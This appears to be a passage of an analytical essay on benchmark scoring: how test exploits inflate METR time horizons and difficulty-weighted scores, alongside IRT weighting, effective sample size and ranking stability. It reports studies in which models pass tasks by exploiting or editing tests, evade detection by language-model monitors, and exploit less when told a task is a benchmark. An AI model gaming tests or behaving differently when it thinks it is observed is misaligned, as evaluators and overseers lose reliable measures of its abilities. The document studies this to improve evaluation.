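METR's standard treatment of exploits is a reasonable default, but it can score a model too low or too high. A model that exploits a task it could have solved honestly is marked as failing, and an undetected exploit still counts as a success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs, so they don't see exploits that the flagging missed.

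Scoring Sol's exploits differently changed its time horizon far more than errors in the human times probably do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting Sol's exploits as successes instead of failures multiplied its time horizon by at least 24. The robustness check also found that the rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the long-run trend is more robust than any one model's figure. But it did not test different ways of scoring exploits, and a growing exploit rate could also distort the trend.

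METR considered none of its three figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It believed that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it did not think the model would enable fully automated AI research. The standard figure is consistent with that view, since it put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

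METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new measurements in November. The longer tasks should reduce the magnification, though they also give models more tasks to exploit.

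### Which tasks models exploit

If models mostly exploit hard tasks, difficulty weighting raises the share of their credit that comes from exploits. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploits directly. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and tells models to follow the instructions, so every pass is an exploit.

GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified when researchers changed one expected result, and 54% when they added a contradictory test. On short programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Models could read and edit the tests in all these cases. Hiding the tests, as SWE-bench Verified does, cut exploits almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

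Models exploited the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even exploiting a difficult task may require a model to spend time understanding the code. The finding seems to weaken the objection to difficulty weighting, but on an ordinary benchmark a model has little reason to exploit an easy task it can solve. It is therefore more relevant to compare the share of successes that are exploits on easy and hard tasks.

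Let s be the chance that a model solves a task honestly and e the chance that it exploits the task when it would otherwise fail. The share of its passes that are exploits is

e(1 − s) / (s + e(1 − s))

This is the know-or-guess formula with exploits in place of lucky guesses. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks honestly and passes 70% of the rest by exploiting the test, while it solves 10% of hard tasks honestly and passes 40% of the rest by exploits. Exploits make up 7% of its passes on easy tasks and 78% on hard ones. Its exploit rate on the hard tasks would have to fall below 1% for the two shares to be equal.

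With 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, exploits make up 15% of this model's credit on a plain count. If other models behave the same way, weighting each task by the inverse of its solve rate raises that share to 21%. If experts instead make each hard task worth ten easy ones, the share rises to 46%. Weighting by difficulty can therefore increase the share of credit that comes from exploits, even though the exploit rate is lower on hard tasks.

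The example assumes that models turn to exploits after an honest attempt fails. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this. When they let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average exploit rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

Exploit rates also depend on the instructions. On one set of short problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the longer tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. This option works somewhat like credit for "I don't know", because it gives a model that cannot solve a task an acceptable alternative to exploiting the test.

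Exploits are harder to detect afterwards on complex tasks. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of exploits on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the longer ones. If a reviewer caught 60% of the exploits on the hard tasks in the earlier example and marked them as failures, undetected exploits would still make up 59% of the model's remaining passes on those tasks.

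### When many models find the same exploit

A popular exploit, such as a widely memorised answer key, raises a task's solve rate. If difficulty weights come from solve rates, the task's weight then falls, which partly corrects for the exploit.

| Models that exploit the task | Total passes | Credit under inverse solve rate | Credit under surprise weighting (bits) | Share of passes that are exploits |
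|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15 | 3.9 | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 7 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 71% |
| 15 | 17 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 88% |

Under the inverse solve rate, the models' total credit on a task is always 30, so a popular exploit moves most of it from the honest solvers to the models using the exploit. When 15 models share an exploit, each gets less than a fifth of the credit it would get as the only one using it. The two models that solved the task honestly lose even more, with each one's credit falling from 15 to 1.8.

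The correction hardly works when only one model finds an exploit. If only one of the 30 models exploits the task, it earns 10 points, about as much as for solving six tasks that 60% of models solve. If no model solved the task honestly, the exploit would earn 30. EIP has the same weakness because it gives a sole solver the task's whole difficulty score.

When difficulty is measured by human completion time, an eight-hour task keeps its eight-hour rating even if every model exploits it. A shared exploit may then have little effect on the ranking, since all the models gain, but it makes every model's time horizon too long.

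Real exploits fall between these two cases. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each run. With no instruction against exploits, all but one model used them, and they accounted for 37.1% of all passes. On average, models passed 41.5% of the time and solved the task honestly 26.1% of the time. Spread evenly over the tasks, that would be about six honest solvers and three or four exploiters per task. If a task's weight is the inverse of its solve rate, the exploits would lower that weight from 3.8 to 2.4.

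The exploits were not spread evenly over the models, however. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. Kouremetis also found that the strictest prompt forbidding exploits reduced them from 33.0% to 8.5% but made four models use them more. An evaluator who relies on prompts could therefore remove the exploits that most models share, and the remaining exploits, used by only a few models, would then earn more credit.

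In multiple-choice benchmarks, *BenchMarker* marks an item as contaminated if the same question appears online. Models tend to do better on these items, as one would expect if many of them saw the same web pages in training. Solve-rate weights would therefore reduce the credit for these items.

These labels are moderate evidence. The toolkit's best web-search method agreed with human annotators on 71% of them, and some contaminated items went undetected. Such mistakes mix clean and contaminated items, which can hide real differences in accuracy.

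Weighting by information would not reliably discount exploits either. If stronger models find an exploit more often than weaker ones, success on the task rises with estimated ability. An IRT fit would then give the task a high discrimination, and the best weights would reward the exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally exploited more, although the newer Claude models in their study did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

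That pattern may be weaker in more recent models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to use exploits on complex tasks. But models still differ widely. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative analysis based on a few days' work, estimates an average exploit rate of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. With gaps that wide, some exploits are probably used by only a few models, and solve-rate weights discount those exploits the least.

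Fable 5.2's exploit rate also depended on whether the prompt described the task as a test. In one environment, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Two leaderboards with identical tasks and weights could therefore give Fable 5.2 different amounts of credit for exploits because of one sentence in the prompt.

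## Whether reweighting adds noise and changes model rankings

Difficulty weighting puts much of the credit on a few items, so guesses, faulty answer keys and exploits on those items distort the score. It also makes the score less precise, even if every success is honest, because luck averages out less over a few items.

### The effective sample size

Suppose a model has a chance pᵢ of solving item i, and its results on different items are independent. Each result has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Multiplying a result by its weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, and the variances of independent results add up. The weighted score therefore has the variance

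Var(S) = Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)²

If p is the same for every item, this simplifies to p(1 − p)/n_eff, where

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision as the weighted set. Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy items with a weight of 1 and 10 hard items with a weight of 10. The weights add up to 190 and their squares to 1,090, so n_eff is 190²/1,090, or about 33.

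The table compares other schemes on the same benchmark, assuming that 27 of 30 models solve each easy item and 3 of 30 solve each hard one.

| Scheme | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 |
| Inverse solve rate | 36 |
| Hard items worth ten easy ones | 33 |
| Surprise weighting | 20 |
| Only hard items count | 10 |

Surprise weighting loses more precision here than weighting by the inverse solve rate because it gives easy items almost no credit (0.15 bits each, against 3.3 for a hard item). EIP loses a similar amount of precision. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 100 questions, the credit for easy, medium and hard answers implies an effective sample size of about 29.

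These figures are only a rough guide, because p varies between items. If a model solves 95% of easy items, chance affects its results on them very little, but its results on hard items can vary a lot. Moving weight to the hard items can therefore reduce precision more than expected from n_eff.

### Comparing two models

Weighting can make scores noisier and still make it easier to tell two models apart, if it widens the gap between them enough. Suppose two models both solve 95% of the easy items, but one solves 10% of the hard items and the other 30%. On the plain average, the second model leads by 2 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Giving each hard item a weight of 10 raises the lead to 10.5 points and the standard error to 9.2, so the lead grows from 0.6 to 1.1 standard errors.

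If both models solve 20% of the hard items, but one solves 95% of the easy items and the other 90%, weighting cuts the better model's lead from 1.1 standard errors to 0.25. The table adds a third case, in which the better model leads on both kinds of item. The last two columns give the chance that the better model scores lower, with ties split evenly.

| Better model (easy, hard) | Other model (easy, hard) | Lead, plain | Lead, weighted | Wrong order, plain | Wrong order, weighted |
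|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 30% | 95%, 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 28% | 13% |
| 95%, 20% | 90%, 20% | 1.1 | 0.25 | 13% | 40% |
| 95%, 30% | 90%, 10% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5% | 8% |

In the third case, the better model's lead is four times as large on hard items as on easy ones, and a weight of 10 still makes the comparison slightly worse. The lead in standard errors is largest when each item's weight is proportional to

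d / v

where d is the difference between the two models' success rates on the item and v is the sum of their variances, p(1 − p) for each model. Information weights follow the same rule, since they divide the rate at which success rises with ability by the variance. In the third case d/v is 0.36 for easy items and 0.67 for hard ones, so a hard item should count about 1.8 times as much as an easy one. Even that ideal weight raises the lead only from 1.66 to 1.72 standard errors.

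Weighting hard items heavily therefore helps only if the real difference between the models is almost entirely on those items, and evaluators usually don't know in advance whether it is. Choosing the weights after seeing the scores would not solve this, because the weights would then favour whichever items one model happened to get right.

Adding hard items works much better than giving more weight to the existing ones. If the benchmark in the first case had 100 hard items that counted equally, instead of 10 with a weight of 10, the expected scores would be the same but the lead would be 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.1. Repeated runs also help, but they don't correct the result if the ten hard items happen to suit one of the models, because every run uses the same ten items.

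### How far real rankings move

Reweighting usually changes model rankings on real benchmarks only a little. Zhang and colleagues compared EIP's ranking of their 30 models with the ranking by accuracy and found a Kendall's tau of 0.85. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.85 means that EIP and accuracy disagree on about 33 of the 435 pairs. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of these disagreements are between models with similar scores. Noise also matters most for those pairs.

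Hariri and colleagues tested many more methods and took more care to average out luck. They ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on every question of four 30-question mathematics contests, then ranked the models with 72 methods. Depending on the contest, the average tau between plain accuracy and the other methods was 0.93 to 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods gave exactly the same order as accuracy.

Weighting by the inverse solve rate was one of the exceptions. On HMMT'25, the hardest contest, its tau with plain accuracy was about 0.81, so the two methods ranked about 18 of the 190 model pairs in opposite orders. At least six of the 20 models averaged between 33% and 38% accuracy on that contest, so a modest change in weights could easily reorder them. When Hariri and colleagues pooled all 120 questions from the four contests, the tau for inverse weighting was no longer below 0.85.

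With 80 runs per question, random variation between runs can explain only a small part of this disagreement. It matters much more with a single run, as is usual. On HMMT'25, the accuracy ranking from one run had an average tau of 0.79 with the accuracy ranking from all 80. Using one run instead of 80 therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching to difficulty weights did.

Among the IRT models, a standard Rasch fit reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly on all four contests, as the theory predicts, but the 3PL model's tau with accuracy was only 0.84 on AIME'24 and 0.79 on BrUMO'25. These contests ask for worked-out answers that a model can hardly guess, so the 3PL model's guessing parameter has little to capture. The ranking changes probably come from the difficulty of estimating three parameters per question from 20 models.

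Hariri and colleagues use plain accuracy as their reference ranking, so a method that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. They give an example in which two reasonable methods disagree. Model A solves six of eight questions, B solves five and C solves two. Accuracy puts A first. The Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from head-to-head wins, puts B first, partly because C beats A on two questions and never beats B. Repeating these results a million times would change neither ranking. More data can make each method's ranking more certain, but it can't show which method measures the right thing.

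### Why a stable ranking may still be wrong

Zhang and colleagues cite EIP's stability as a reason to trust it. They removed models at random and recalculated the scores, repeating this 50 times for each number of models removed. When they removed half of the 30 models, the ranking of the rest had an average correlation of 0.993 with their original order. The ranking of questions by difficulty changed more, with a correlation of 0.938.

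This shows that EIP's ranking does not depend heavily on which other models are in the table, which reasonably addresses one concern about scores based on solve rates. But a plain average passes the same test perfectly, because removing one model never changes another model's accuracy.

The test also reuses the same answers. If Qwen2-0.5B guessed some hard questions correctly, those guesses count in the full calculation and in every reduced one. Removing models also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. To measure the noise from luck, an evaluator would have to rerun the models with the answer options reordered, or draw new questions.

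A grader with consistent biases can rank models repeatably but inaccurately. Hariri and colleagues compared eight ways of grading answers on the pooled contests, using 11 of the models. One method ignored the answer key and relied on another language model's opinion of each answer. Of the eight methods, it had the highest agreement between single-run rankings and its own 80-run ranking (0.90), but the lowest between single-run rankings and the ranking by accuracy (0.82).

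### Item choices that fail to carry over

Information weights rely on estimates of each item's properties, and those estimates should hold up when the setting changes slightly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this with translated benchmarks. The study evaluated 102 language models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in seven languages and six subject areas. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

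For each language, and for each subject area in MMLU, they fitted the Rasch, 2PL and 3PL models and kept the half of the items that gave the most information about an average language model. They then checked whether accuracy on that half ranked language models in the same order as accuracy on all the items. The table shows the median rank correlation for language models not used in the fitting.

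| How the items were picked | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2PL | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 3PL | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.7 |

On MGSM, a random half of the items did as well as the other selections. On MMLU, the Rasch selection kept the ranking intact, which suggests that it discarded items that nearly all language models solved or nearly all missed. The 3PL selection did no better than chance. The gap was similar when Dhar and colleagues picked MMLU items in one language and tested the ranking in another, with correlations of 0.88 for Rasch, 0.78 for 2PL and 0.73 for 3PL.

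Within a language, the discrimination estimates were the main cause. When the researchers picked items using only the 2PL model's difficulty estimates, the correlation on MMLU was 0.93, and adding discrimination cut it to 0.83. Discrimination also differed most between translations, with an average correlation of only about 0.10 between an item's values in two languages, against roughly 0.5 for difficulty. Estimates from two separate halves of the language models agreed well within one language, so these differences probably reflect the translations more than estimation noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found much less agreement when they split their models in half, at least for the most discriminating items.

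Difficulty was more stable but still varied across languages. Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items they tested were significantly easier or harder in translation than in English, after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. Weights based on English results would therefore give some items too much credit in Swahili and others too little.

However, these results don't show that Rasch rankings are more accurate. Dhar and colleagues judged each selection by its agreement with plain accuracy on the full set, which may favor the Rasch model because it estimates ability from the number of correct answers alone. A 2PL selection that drops poorly discriminating items might measure ability better and still agree less with full-set accuracy, especially if some of the dropped items have wrong answer keys.

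### What benchmark rankings can show

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the order of models on a benchmark is more trustworthy than their scores. His main evidence comes from image recognition, where models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image sets. Researchers built a set called ImageNot from noisy web data, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracies don't carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

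An earlier experiment, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. On one of its new ImageNet test sets, each of the 13 best classifiers lost between 0.5 and 1 percentage point of accuracy, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

If model rankings stay the same across datasets, plain accuracy already predicts a good deal about how models will compare elsewhere, and a reweighted score is worth using only if it predicts better. Hardt's argument is also a reason for caution about the size of a weighted lead. A model that scores 58% on a weighted scale may well be better than one that scores 33%, but the 25-point gap depends on the weights and would probably change on another set of questions.

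The image results may not fully apply to today's language models. ImageNot compared model designs trained from scratch on the same data, but competing language models are trained on different data, which may include a benchmark's questions. Hardt's book acknowledges critics' argument that benchmarks invite gaming and that researchers may build models that exploit artifacts in the data. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. An exploit that works on only one benchmark would keep that benchmark's ranking from carrying over to others, and difficulty weights can magnify the exploit's effect.

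### Testing the weights by prediction

The most informative test of a weighting scheme is whether its scores predict results on new items or benchmarks better than plain accuracy does. Real skill on hard problems should carry over to new tests, while lucky guesses, memorised answer keys and exploits of a particular grader mostly should not. The weighted score should therefore predict better than accuracy if difficulty weighting mainly rewards skill, and worse if it mainly rewards luck and artifacts.

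Plain accuracy and weighted scores each have an advantage in predicting the same kind of score on a second benchmark. A fairer test would be to predict success on new hard items that people have checked, with difficulty set by human judgement or by models outside the comparison. The evaluator should also fix the weights before scoring the new models.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) came closest to this test in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 language models. They then scored six other language models at 61 to 94 points during training and used each score on one benchmark to predict the model's rank on another that tests a similar ability, pairing MMLU with the science test ARC Challenge, for example. They always ranked models on the second benchmark by accuracy, which if anything favoured accuracy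 as a predictor.

The study compared three methods. The first scored models by accuracy on randomly chosen items. The second also used random items but replaced accuracy with the 2PL ability estimate, which weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, used the same kind of estimate but gave each model the items most informative at its current estimated ability, as some computerised exams do. The table shows the average number of places between predicted and actual ranks, so lower is better.

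| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| 2PL ability, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

The 2PL ability estimate predicted better than accuracy at every test size. Part of its advantage on short tests may come from correcting for an unusually easy or hard draw of items, which would explain why the gap shrinks from 5.9 places with 10 items to 0.7 with 500. Fluid Benchmarking reportedly also did better than accuracy on the full benchmarks.

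Hofmann and colleagues measured noise as how much each model's score jumped between neighbouring points in training. With 500 random items, the 2PL estimate, which reweights items, was slightly noisier than accuracy (10.9 against 10.2 on their measure). Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, chooses items to suit the model and cut the figure to 4.9. A random 100 items from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while the 100 chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01, because it rarely picks items with low discrimination.

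These results are for information weights, which give no extra credit for difficulty, so they offer little support for difficulty weights. The study also included two existing subsets of harder items, which amount to an extreme form of difficulty weighting. MAGI, a hard version of MMLU with 1,848 items, missed the actual rank by 14.5 places on average, compared with 8.3 for Fluid Benchmarking with the same number of items. SMART, a 460-item version of ARC Challenge, missed by 15.9 places, compared with 14.0 for Fluid Benchmarking. Neither comparison shows how well plain accuracy on the full benchmark would have done.

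The six test models were also far from the frontier, with between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters. Many of the scores came from early in training, when abilities change quickly and rankings are easier to get right. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method has a further weakness for a model stronger than all those used in the fitting. It gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the earlier models solved, so it can't separate the hardest items.

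Other studies have run partial versions of the test. Sun and colleagues found that subsets balanced for difficulty, without favouring hard items, predicted rankings on other benchmarks somewhat better than the full sets did. Zhou and colleagues' more complex IRT models at best predicted held-back answers barely better than the Rasch model did. None of these studies tested whether EIP, the inverse solve rate or surprise weighting predicts new results.

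Zhang and colleagues could run such a test on the data they already have. Their table covers six benchmarks, so they could calculate EIP and accuracy from five of them, check which better predicts the models' success on the hard questions of the sixth, and repeat this for each benchmark. The full EIP calculation takes less than a hundredth of a second on an ordinary computer. They could have people choose the hard questions and check the answer keys, so that the test isn't biased toward EIP. The most useful comparison would be between Qwen2-0.5B and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, because EIP ranks the smaller Qwen model first. If that ranking is right, the Qwen model should also tend to do better on hard questions that weren't used to calculate its score.
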